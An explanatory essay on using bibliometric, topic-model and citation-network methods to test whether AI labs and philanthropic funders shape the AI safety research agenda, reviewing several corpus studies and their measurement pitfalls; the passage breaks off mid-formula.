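# Bibliometric and network methods for detecting who influences the AI safety research agenda

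## What agenda influence is and what publication data can record

Bibliometrics is the quantitative study of publications, including how many papers a group writes, what those papers cite, and who wrote them and for which employer. Network analysis uses the same records but treats authors or papers as points, with a line wherever two people wrote together or one paper cites another. Sociologists of science have used both methods for decades to follow how fields change direction. AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious unintended harm, and people in the field often claim that a few AI companies and philanthropic donors decide what everyone else works on. Researchers can use both methods to check that claim against the published record.

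A field's research agenda is the distribution of its effort over topics and problem framings at a given time. Agenda influence is a change in that distribution that would not have happened without a given actor's money, staff, models or ideas. The actors that matter most in AI safety are labs and funders. A lab is a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A funder is an organization, usually philanthropic, that pays for others' research, such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025).

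The definition of influence contains a comparison. Call the fraction of a group's papers that falls under one topic in one period its topic share. Then, for any actor and topic:

influence = topic share as it happened − topic share as it would have been without the actor

Publication data supply only the first term, so a method for detecting influence is in effect a way of guessing the second from something else.

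### Five explanations for one rise

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by studying what happens inside it. It makes a good test case because it has clearly grown. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to mid-2026. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers and 657 of those, or 28 per cent, as interpretability, more than any other safety topic. From 2020 to 2022, the largest safety topic was adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs crafted to fool a model. Interpretability passed it in 2023. The post was not peer-reviewed, but its data and code are public. Safety papers of every kind multiplied, from 9 in 2019 to 999 at the two 2026 conferences it covers,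 so the raw counts are weak evidence about the agenda, and the change to explain is interpretability's rise in rank.

Labs may have steered people into the topic, meaning that they caused people to work on something they would not otherwise have chosen. Anthropic has an interpretability team under Chris Olah, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a curated survey of the field. In 2025 the company also released open-source tools for tracing circuits inside models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly that working out what models are thinking seems "a task of overriding importance". Anthropic would have steered a doctoral student who read that argument, downloaded the tools and dropped another project as a result.

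Funders may have steered the agenda instead. In 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million for projects within certain research directions, and anyone could apply. One of these directions was interpretability. In that part of the call, *Interpretability*, Olah (2021) asked for work towards being able to "reverse engineer" trained networks into algorithms that people can understand.

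Selection means that an actor backs or hires people who already work on the topics it likes, without changing what they do. Open Philanthropy's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship* described a scheme for doctoral students who were already "interested in research" that lowers the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Such a student may well thank the funder in a paper, but the acknowledgement would look the same if the funder had changed the student's mind.

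A common shock is an event that moves labs, funders and independent researchers at once. The rise of large language models is the obvious candidate. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tallies research by subject. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 English-language articles on these models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886 per cent. Researchers can become curious about how these models behave without a grant. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the funder was slow to act on the view that advances in AI capabilities had raised the returns to technical safety work. By that account, the funder was itself reacting to the shock.

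The last explanation is relabelling. Work on "explainable AI" overlaps with interpretability research and began before the current enthusiasm for it. The LessWrong count classes explainable AI as outside safety, so an author who replaces "explainable AI" with "interpretability" can get the same research counted as safety work.

The invented numbers in the table show how alike these can look. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each write one paper a year, and the number of interpretability papers rises from 10 one year to 20 the next.

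| Explanation | Where the ten extra papers come from | Second-year papers without the lab or funder |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by a lab | Ten people leave robustness to use a lab's new tools | 10 |
| Steering by a funder | Ten people leave robustness to answer a call for proposals | 10 |
| Selection | Ten people change topic for their own reasons, and a funder then backs them | 20 |
| Common shock | A new kind of model, which some company would have built anyway, draws in ten people | 20 |
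| Relabelling | Ten people carry on as before under a new name | 20 by label; by content, 20 in the first year too |

A topic count rises from 10 to 20 in every row. Adding funding acknowledgements does not show whether a funder steered the research or selected it, because the funder's name appears on the same ten papers either way.

Two of the boundaries are less clear than the table shows. If the ten people in the selection row would otherwise have left research for lack of pay, the grants raised the topic's share and so influenced the agenda without steering anyone to a new topic. The common shock is also ambiguous, because a particular lab made the new model. Whether the resulting research counts as that lab's influence depends on whether a rival would have released something comparable a few months later, which no bibliographic record can establish.

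### Channels of influence and the traces they leave

Salaries and grants are the forms of influence that publication data record most clearly. An employee's paper normally lists the employer as an affiliation, and a grantee's paper may carry a funding acknowledgement, which names whoever paid for or supported the work. These records show that money changed hands, but not that it changed the topic. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, playing down his own power to direct research: "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." An executive has reasons to understate his influence, but if Altman is right, the agenda inside a lab depends mostly on whom it hires. Much of the apparent steering by labs would then come from selecting researchers who already wanted to work on those topics.

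Fellowships are harder to detect. The Open Philanthropy fellowship, now paused, paid doctoral students a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 of research support a year, plus tuition, until the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Students publish under their university's name, so the fellowship appears in a paper only if the student acknowledges it. Mentoring can appear as co-authorship, as an acknowledgement or not at all. The LessWrong count searched the papers' full texts for supporters, with the stated caveat that it can miss mentors credited deep in an appendix.

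Computing time and access to models are forms of in-kind (non-monetary) support, which papers record only partly. A paper's methods section usually names the model studied, which shows that the work relied on a lab's product, but free credits or early access come to light only if the authors mention them. Scarce computing power can also affect where researchers work. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, a news report of April 2024, argued that safety researchers would have to work for the big technology companies to get enough computing power. The data record such a move as a hire, without the reason for it.

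Influence through prestige leaves almost no trace in publication data, because reference lists don't record legitimacy. At least one funder has counted on this kind of influence. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), which explains a grant to OpenAI, predicted that close involvement with a leading AI organisation would also increase safety work elsewhere, by giving the work more legitimacy and offering better careers to people who wanted to do it.

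Others can cite a published agenda. For 2025, Arb Research lists a technical approach from Google DeepMind and recommended research directions from Anthropic, and records no public alignment agenda for OpenAI. But many readers will follow an agenda without citing it, or change their minds long before they write anything. One such change is on record only because the reader happened to post about it on a forum. In *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, a reply to the 2021 call, the writer describes being "significantly more interested and optimistic" about reverse-engineering interpretability than four years earlier.

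### How labs and funders overlap

Labs and funders are not always separate enough to compare their influence on the agenda. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board, oversee safety and governance work there with one other director, and visit about once a week. He planned to argue for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their designers intend, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about funding for safety research.

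The same page discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Arb Research list Karnofsky among the people connected with that company's safety work. If OpenAI's papers leaned further towards alignment after 2017, it would be hard to say whose influence that was. Open Philanthropy itself made it a question for later review whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

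Labs also act as funders. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of more than $10 million, dating from October 2023, with contributions from all four companies and from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. An outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. The grants followed calls for proposals on set themes, including biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI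 agents. The grantees include the research organisations Apollo Research and FAR.AI. If a paper's acknowledgements name the AI Safety Fund, the support comes from a pool of company and philanthropic money, so an analyst who has to code it as either "lab" or "funder" will misclassify it.

Fellowships also mix philanthropic and lab influence. Coefficient Giving says that it has supported MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs early-career researchers with expert mentors, and that MATS alumni work at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. It does not say who employs the mentors, but the post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that lab staff appear on many safety papers led by outsiders, which it attributes to co-authoring and mentoring. When a lab employee mentors a fellow funded by a philanthropist, the fellow may choose a topic with both the funder and the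 mentor in mind.

The influence of funders and labs is also hard to separate in interpretability. Olah wrote the funder's 2021 call for work on the subject. Arb Research name him as head of Anthropic's interpretability team, and Amodei credits him as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme of this kind. A researcher who answered the 2021 call took a funder's money to pursue an idea that could equally be attributed to a lab.

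The people who produce these counts are part of the network they measure, though I would not call their numbers suspect. Coefficient Giving lists CSET (ETO's parent) and BlueDot Impact (a training organisation) as grantees. BlueDot's small-grants scheme paid for the LessWrong count, and Arb Research names Coefficient Giving as its source of funding.

### What the databases hold and what they miss

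Most studies draw on a mix of six sources. OpenAlex is a free catalogue of scholarly works, with their authors, institutions and citations. Semantic Scholar covers similar ground and holds the full text of many papers. Scopus, a subscription database from Elsevier, indexes vetted journals and conference proceedings, so it covers formal publications better than preprints. DBLP is a computer science bibliography with careful lists of authors and venues but no abstracts, so it is better for studying co-authorship than topics. OpenReview hosts submissions and reviews for large machine learning conferences. Authors post preprints on arXiv, often before peer review, and choose the subject labels.

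Merging sources still leaves gaps in the data. ETO's *Documentation* of its Merged Academic Corpus describes more than 280 million articles from OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv and two other sources. About half of the records have no abstract, and 21 per cent have no author. The corpus does not link units to their parent companies, so "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" count as two organisations. ETO also warns that the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, which could make recent changes in the agenda hard to date.

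Even a well-run scholarly database would miss some safety research. The LessWrong count covers only papers accepted at conferences, so it leaves out the workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts that, by its own account, make up a large part of the field's work. Labs can also keep results private, and ETO cannot tell how much commercial research goes unpublished. Other lab work is public but in formats that scholarly databases can easily miss. Arb Research note that OpenAI's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, run to 60 pages and contain much of the company's public safety work. The same survey lists a progress update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders (a popular technique for splitting a network's activity into readable parts). That update could directly affect what other interpretability researchers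 do next, but a citation index can easily lack it.

A database of papers covers university research more fully than lab research, because university researchers need papers for their careers and lab researchers often do not. In OpenAlex, this gap extends to Anthropic's papers. An analyst who finds little lab output before a shift in topics may have missed lab work that the database does not include.

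### Three ways to build a corpus

A corpus is the set of papers that a study counts as belonging to the field. Researchers have to decide which papers to include because the leading repositories have no single category for AI safety, as ETO's *How we define AI safety* points out.

The easiest way to find papers on a topic is a keyword search. It is transparent and anyone can repeat it, but it matches words rather than content. A search for "interpretability" will catch a paper on the interpretability of hospital scans and miss a study of a model's internal circuits that uses neither that word nor a related term. It is also the method most vulnerable to relabelling, because keyword counts can't distinguish a change in fashionable vocabulary from a change in research effort.

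A classifier evaluates each text as a whole. The LessWrong count used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to sort papers by title and abstract into AI safety, general AI work and two classes close to AI safety: one for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, and one for ethics and fairness. The post calls the border between these classes "inherently fuzzy" and publishes the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can check individual decisions.

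Selecting work by hand is slower than the other two methods, but it can include work they leave out, such as the labs' informal output. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and arranged about 800 links to papers and blog posts. They left out misuse and policy, among other things, and say that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". A curated list also depends on what the curators happen to know and like.

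ETO's count of AI safety articles combines hand labels, keywords and a statistical classifier. Working from a written definition, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these using the same definition, and their labels agreed with the staff's 75 per cent of the time. The team then wrote 83 rules, most of them matches on keywords, venues or dates, used the rules to produce rough labels for a larger set, and trained the classifier on those labels.

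On articles with human labels, the model had a precision of 73.1 per cent (the share of flagged articles that are about AI safety) and a recall of 79.8 per cent (the share of AI safety articles that it flags). ETO's *AI safety*, which has the newest count, covers 2019 to 2024 and credits 11,829 articles (21 per cent) to authors at American organisations and 6,772 (12 per cent) to authors at Chinese ones. Those shares imply a total of about 56,000. At the stated error rates, about 41,000 of these would be correct, 15,000 would not belong, and the model would have missed another 10,000. The true total would then be around 51,000, fairly close to the count because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Errors within a single topic may be less balanced. If the false hits cluster in explainability, for example, that topic's share is too high. The real error may also be larger, since ETO chose many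 of the articles for labelling because they looked relevant, and safety is a small part of AI research. Some of the rules also used the year of publication as a clue, so part of the measured growth could come from the tool.

The definition matters as much as the error rate. ETO deliberately defines AI safety broadly, including robustness, explainability and bias. This helps explain why its total is about 24 times that of the LessWrong post, though ETO also covers far more venues. It excludes most policy research and, by an explicit rule, research agendas, which are among the few documents in which a lab or funder states what it wants others to do. The ten companies with the most articles include Microsoft with 326, IBM with 241 and Robert Bosch with 93, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The dataset may fairly represent research on dependable machine learning in general, but it is a poor starting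 point for asking whether Anthropic moved the field towards interpretability.

Comparing editions of the count is even riskier. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, 30 per cent of them (some 13,500) with American authors. The newest edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, a much busier year, yet it counts fewer American articles. It also shows yearly American output growing by 66 per cent from 2019 to 2024, so the total fell because the data changed. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that the team had removed the Web of Science database, and with it roughly 7 per cent of publications, and had rebuilt the records of who works where, which lowered some counts.

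## Topic models and counts of what labs and universities publish

To infer a research agenda from a set of papers, researchers must first sort the papers by subject. They can use a statistical model to find words that tend to occur together, cluster papers with similar abstracts, or have a language model label each paper using a list of definitions. They can then compare the share of papers on each topic at labs and universities. The result depends on the sorting method, the number of topics and the total used to calculate the shares.

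### From text to topic shares

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), introduced by David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan in 2003, is the classic statistical model for this job. A survey, *Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA) and Topic modeling* (2017), counts it among the most popular methods of its kind. LDA assumes that the author of a document first settles on a mix of topics, say 20 per cent A, 50 per cent B and 30 per cent C, and then produces each word by picking a topic at random in those proportions and a word from that topic's vocabulary. This assumption is unrealistic but useful. *The Shifting Attention of Political Leaders* (2022) explains that the algorithm works through the process in reverse to estimate the mix of topics most likely to have produced the words.

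In symbols, for K topics:

1. For each topic k, draw a distribution over words: φ_k ~ Dirichlet(β).
2. For each document d, draw topic proportions: θ_d ~ Dirichlet(α).
3. For each word position in document d, draw a topic z from θ_d, then draw the word from that topic's distribution, φ_z.

A draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a list of proportions that add up to one, and α and β control how even the lists tend to be. The chance that any given word in document d is the word w is then

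p(w | d) = Σ_k θ_dk × φ_kw

A topic model infers topics from the words in the papers, which are the only observed data. The analyst chooses the number of topics, K, and usually names each topic after reading its most probable words. A group's share for topic k in one year is the average of θ_dk, the proportion of topic k in paper d, over the papers the group published that year.

Ordinary LDA gives a topic the same vocabulary in every year, but Blei and John Lafferty's dynamic topic model of 2006 lets the vocabulary change. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) explains that each topic has its own word distribution in each period, and that the parameters behind it follow a random walk, so this year's values equal last year's plus random noise. A topic dominated by "explainable" in one year could therefore be dominated by "interpretability" five years later and still count as a single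 topic. The typical mix of topics drifts in the same way. Because the model favours gradual change, it tends to spread a sudden jump over the neighbouring years, which makes the jump harder to date.

Clustering starts from an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar lists. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) clustered more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences. They computed an embedding from each paper's title and abstract, compressed the embeddings to fewer dimensions, and ran an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. This produced over 300 topics, which ChatGPT-5 then summarised and named. They did not use a language model to assign papers to topics because they found the results unstable at this scale.

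Kirchner and colleagues (2022) used the same idea in an early study of the alignment literature, *Researching Alignment Research*. They collected preprints and forum posts, embedded them with SPECTER, an encoder made for scientific papers, and split them into five clusters with k-means. K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, and they acknowledged that the choice of five was partly subjective. They also trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers. It scored 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means that it ranked a random alignment paper above a random other paper three times out of four. The forum version, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, reports that they were surprised when alignment preprints seemed to be declining, traced the decline to a gap in their own corpus, and repaired the dataset. Two of the authors had funding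 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that also pays for alignment research.

A language model needs category definitions before it can classify papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used one to classify 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A DeepSeek model read each title and abstract and chose among safety, ethics, reliability (including explainable AI) and general machine learning. It kept borderline papers as candidates, which left 3,172 for safety. A later DeepSeek version then assessed how central safety was to each of these, and 2,182 passed.

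By this count, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Interpretability's share of the safety papers fell from 55.9 to 32.5 per cent, but those percentages imply that the number of interpretability papers still rose from about 19 to 417, or from roughly 0.3 to 2.1 per cent of all accepted papers.

In the LessWrong count of conference papers, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023. In Silva's count, interpretability starts in first place and other topics catch up, because Silva classes robustness work on narrow vision models as reliability. Both definitions are defensible, but someone who believes that Anthropic pulled safety research towards interpretability could cite the LessWrong count and would have to explain away Silva's.

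### Measuring the distance between two groups

The Jensen-Shannon divergence condenses the difference between two groups' topic shares into one number. Let P_k and Q_k be the shares of topic k in the two groups, and M_k the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_k P_k log₂(P_k / M_k) + ½ Σ_k Q_k log₂(Q_k / M_k)

The result is 0 if the two groups have identical shares and 1 if they have no topic in common. The shares below are invented.

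| | Alignment | Interpretability | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Universities | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

For the labs, the sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35), or 0.257 + 0 − 0.161 = 0.096. The universities have the same shares in reverse order, so their sum and the divergence are also 0.096.

If the universities move most of the way towards the labs, to shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while the labs stay where they are, the divergence falls to 0.011. It falls to the same value if the universities stay where they are and the labs move to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A falling divergence therefore shows that the two groups have converged, but an analyst has to check each group's shares to see which one moved.

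The measure also depends on how finely the analyst divides the topics. If alignment and bias were a single topic called "responsible behaviour", both groups would have 0.7 of their papers in it and the divergence would be zero. Small samples, by contrast, inflate the divergence, because two groups that draw on the same mix of topics will still differ by chance if each has only a few dozen papers. An analyst can estimate how large a chance difference could be by shuffling the group labels among the papers many times and recalculating the divergence each time.

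### Five companies and six universities

The preprint *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies and universities published on safety from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The team found 9,439 papers on generative AI and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

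The team found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex for keywords such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex lacks Anthropic's papers, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's output from the companies' websites. They counted every research post on those sites as generative AI research, except system cards, promotions and duplicates, but counted a university paper only if it matched a keyword. They warn that the sample probably understates the companies' impact because they did not collect from Meta's website.

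The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "control" to find safety papers, then had a small OpenAI model confirm or reject each match. The preprint calls this model o3-mini in one place and o4-mini in another. A small OpenAI model also assigned each safety paper to exactly one of eight categories.

They attribute papers by fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI receives half of the paper and half of its citations. They assign an author with several employers to only one, giving priority to institutions in the study. By this count, the universities published 438 safety papers, about 12 per cent of their generative AI research, and the companies published 255, about 16 per cent of theirs.

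Citations give the companies a much larger role. The totals below cover all generative AI research, including safety.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

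Counting only safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the universities. Choice of topic does not seem to explain this, since company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent in a regression that controlled for topic. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier study of AI conferences that also found industry papers more likely to be highly cited.

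However, a lab's apparent influence can depend heavily on one or two famous papers. The dataset lacks the citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters, so the error understates the companies' lead.

Strauss and colleagues find that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation, both of which mostly happen before a product's release. Attention to bias has waned, and they write that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers". "Only" may be too strong, because their chart of paper counts omits categories with fewer than ten papers.

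They then searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for keywords about high-stakes uses and risks of deployed systems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched. The gap comes mostly from medicine (9 company papers and 53 university papers) and misinformation (8 and 53). The companies have 24 papers on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, and the universities have 28. Relative to total output, the topic is about twice as common at the companies. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups across the eight areas is about 0.07, and roughly half of it comes from accuracy. Part of that figure will be due to chance, because there are only about 70 company papers.

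So companies and universities both neglect deployment, and the difference between them is small. Silva also found that only 0.8 per cent of the safety papers at those ten conferences, whoever wrote them, used evidence from deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues offer a reason that would apply to any university, which is that outsiders cannot see companies' usage logs and incident reports.

The study has no variable for funders. A Berkeley paper written on a philanthropic grant counts as academic, so the data cannot show whether donors influenced the universities' choice of topics. The study itself had philanthropic funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The team, which works at the AI Disclosures Project of the Social Science Research Council, recommends in the preprint that companies disclose more data.

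### Safety's share of what labs publish

A simpler statistic is the fraction of a lab's own output that concerns safety. Finke (January 2026) calculated it for 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post with public code. He used a Gemini model to estimate, from the title alone, the probability that each item was about safety, and rounded the result to yes or no. He then fitted a smooth curve over time for each company. The curve rises for OpenAI and slightly for DeepMind, and it falls for Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. The post gives the shares only as charts, and the 90 per cent confidence intervals overlap or nearly do.

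I would put little weight on the ranking of companies in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* Finke says the biggest fault of the analysis is that it counts a blog post and a paper equally. Readers of the forum copy also found that the program had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work, and Finke agreed that he would need to add it. DeepMind's share looks low partly because the company also publishes a lot of natural science.

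Another reader objected that labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, and a new scraper would not fix that. Suppose a lab runs 100 projects a year, 20 of them about safety. If it publishes all 20 and another 20 of the rest, safety is half of its published output. If it publishes 60 of the rest the following year, safety falls to a quarter, although nobody at the lab has changed projects. The fall in Anthropic's curve could have a similar cause, and Finke suggests this when he says the company's product teams may simply have become more vocal.

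Publication policy also affects the larger study. Strauss and colleagues report that several institutions published somewhat less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest decline at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may be withholding research for competitive reasons. If a company withholds research on some topics more than others, the mix of topics it publishes will differ from its actual agenda.

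### Relabelling and classifier error

Even people who know the field well find it hard to track when research agendas change names. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a forum survey, says the field has no common knowledge of which lines of work people have abandoned and which they have only "renamed".

"Alignment" is probably the word most prone to relabelling. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) describe it as a "catch-all term" for aims as different as user engagement and social acceptability. They started with 37,260 abstracts from a language processing archive, kept those with at least two relevant keywords, and removed clusters that were clearly about something else. Their annotators judged 497 of the remaining 790 papers to be about alignment, so more than a third of the papers that passed both automatic filters were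 about other topics.

Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so a paper that makes a chatbot better at following instructions can count as safety research, even though a company would want that work for commercial reasons anyway. Their "testing and evaluation" category also includes ordinary performance benchmarks. Some of the companies' apparent concentration on safety topics could therefore be product development.

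Some of companies' apparent retreat from research on bias may also be relabelling. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release. Each paper could have only one category, so a study that trains a model not to give stereotyped answers might count as alignment and lower the figure for bias. Strauss and colleagues report that the classifier similarly placed several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, under alignment and other categories. Silva's rules put a paper on social bias in language models under ethics, unless it treats bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. The same paper could therefore suggest that companies are retreating from bias research in one dataset but not in the other.

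An analyst could test for relabelling by deleting the fashionable words from the abstracts and classifying them again. If the growth disappears, it was mostly a change in vocabulary. A stricter test would classify papers by their methods sections, since authors can reframe their motivation more easily than they can rename their methods. Neither Silva nor Strauss and colleagues did this; both relied on titles and abstracts.

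Even with fixed definitions, papers near the boundary are hard to classify. Silva reclassified samples with a model from a different family. The two models almost always agreed on whether a paper belonged to ethics or safety at all. They agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.46. Kappa was low partly because most papers pass this test, so two raters who nearly always answered yes would often agree by chance. A statistic less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.79. Where the models disagreed about centrality, a human reader agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases.

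Random errors of this kind would make a difference between labs and universities harder to detect but would not favor either group. Errors that differ between the groups are more worrying. If lab authors usually open their abstracts with a sentence about safe AI and university authors do not, a classifier based on abstracts will overestimate how much safety research the labs publish. Overall accuracy figures cannot reveal this, and checking it would require hand labels for each group separately.

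The number of topics also varies between studies. Kirchner and colleagues use five for alignment alone. For AI as a whole, *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) uses 150, and Xue and colleagues use over 300. The 150-topic study checked its model by confirming that papers from one computer vision conference resemble those from another more than they resemble papers on language or robotics. This check is sensible, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can distinguish interpretability from explainable AI.

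The choice of corpus alone can change which topics appear most prominent. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews a different selection of papers, a large part of which concerns safe reinforcement learning, the problem of keeping a system from doing damage while it learns by trial and error. The review gives little indication that interpretability was the largest topic in the conference counts.

### From a larger share to a set agenda

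Strauss and colleagues conclude that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI "significantly now drive AI's research agenda", and point to the labs' citations as evidence. Companies may be publishing a growing share of their work on alignment and testing, as the measurements indicate, but they have set the agenda only if other researchers have also moved towards those topics because of them.

Labs might instead specialise where they have a comparative advantage. They own the models, have the computing power to retrain them, and collect feedback from large numbers of users, so alignment training is easier for them than for universities. A university group can study bias in a finished product without these resources. Labs and universities could therefore end up working on different topics even if neither influenced the other's choices.

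This explanation fits deployment research less well, because labs have a large advantage in studying how people use their products yet publish little about it. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial and legal reasons not to publicise harm caused by their own systems. I find that plausible, and it would mean that labs specialise in topics that are both easy for them to study and safe to publish.

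If labs set the agenda for universities, the divergence in topic shares should shrink as universities move towards the labs' topics, whereas under specialisation it should stay level or grow. Strauss and colleagues describe universities continuing to work on bias as companies leave it, which looks more like specialisation. In Silva's data, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, however, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025, which is some evidence for agenda-setting. Silva does not separate authors by employer, so these figures cannot show whether universities or labs changed topics.

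Specialisation can be a form of influence. If university researchers give up alignment training because they cannot match a lab's computing power, the labs have changed the agenda. Lab and university publications would then diverge further, and an analyst who looked only for imitation would wrongly conclude that the labs had no effect.

According to a broader literature, industry has narrowed AI research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies which find that AI research is concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially when companies take part. It also cites an estimate that 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Students who expect to work at a lab have a reason to choose its topics in advance. If they do, the lab influences their research even if they never read its papers. However, the 150-topic study finds that inequality between AI topics began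 to rise around 2012, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. They cannot have started the narrowing, although they may have continued it.

The labs' safety frameworks concentrate on biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva argues that these frameworks determine which evaluations people build and, through those, which research can get funded and published. If so, the conference literature should contain plenty of work on these dangers. Silva found 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk combined, or 1.3 per cent of safety research over six years. Some of the missing work probably appears in reports and system cards, which Silva's corpus excludes. But few of the university researchers who write most of the conference papers seem to have taken up the labs' stated priorities.

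## Citation flows and the spread of ideas between groups

Topic shares can show that labs and universities have converged, but they don't link particular university papers to particular lab papers, as citations do. If researchers on philanthropic grants took up a topic after reading lab papers, they would probably cite some of those papers. An analyst can therefore count the citations from one group to another and look for flows larger than expected by chance.

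The table gives such counts for an invented field of 1,000 papers. Labs wrote 100 of them, philanthropic funders supported 200, and the remaining 700 have neither connection. The table includes only citations within the field.

| Citing papers | Citations to lab papers | To funder-backed papers | To other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab (100) | 400 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Funder-backed (200) | 600 | 700 | 700 | 2,000 |
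| Other (700) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 4,200 | 7,000 |

Funder-backed papers cite lab papers 600 times, and lab papers cite funder-backed papers 200 times. These counts are hard to compare directly because the funder-backed group makes twice as many citations and contains twice as many papers that can be cited.

### Observed and expected citations

To correct for size, an analyst divides the observed number of citations by the number to expect if authors ignored who had written or funded a paper. For a citing group g and a cited group h,

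R(g→h) = C(g→h) / E(g→h), where E(g→h) = C(g→all) × N_h / N

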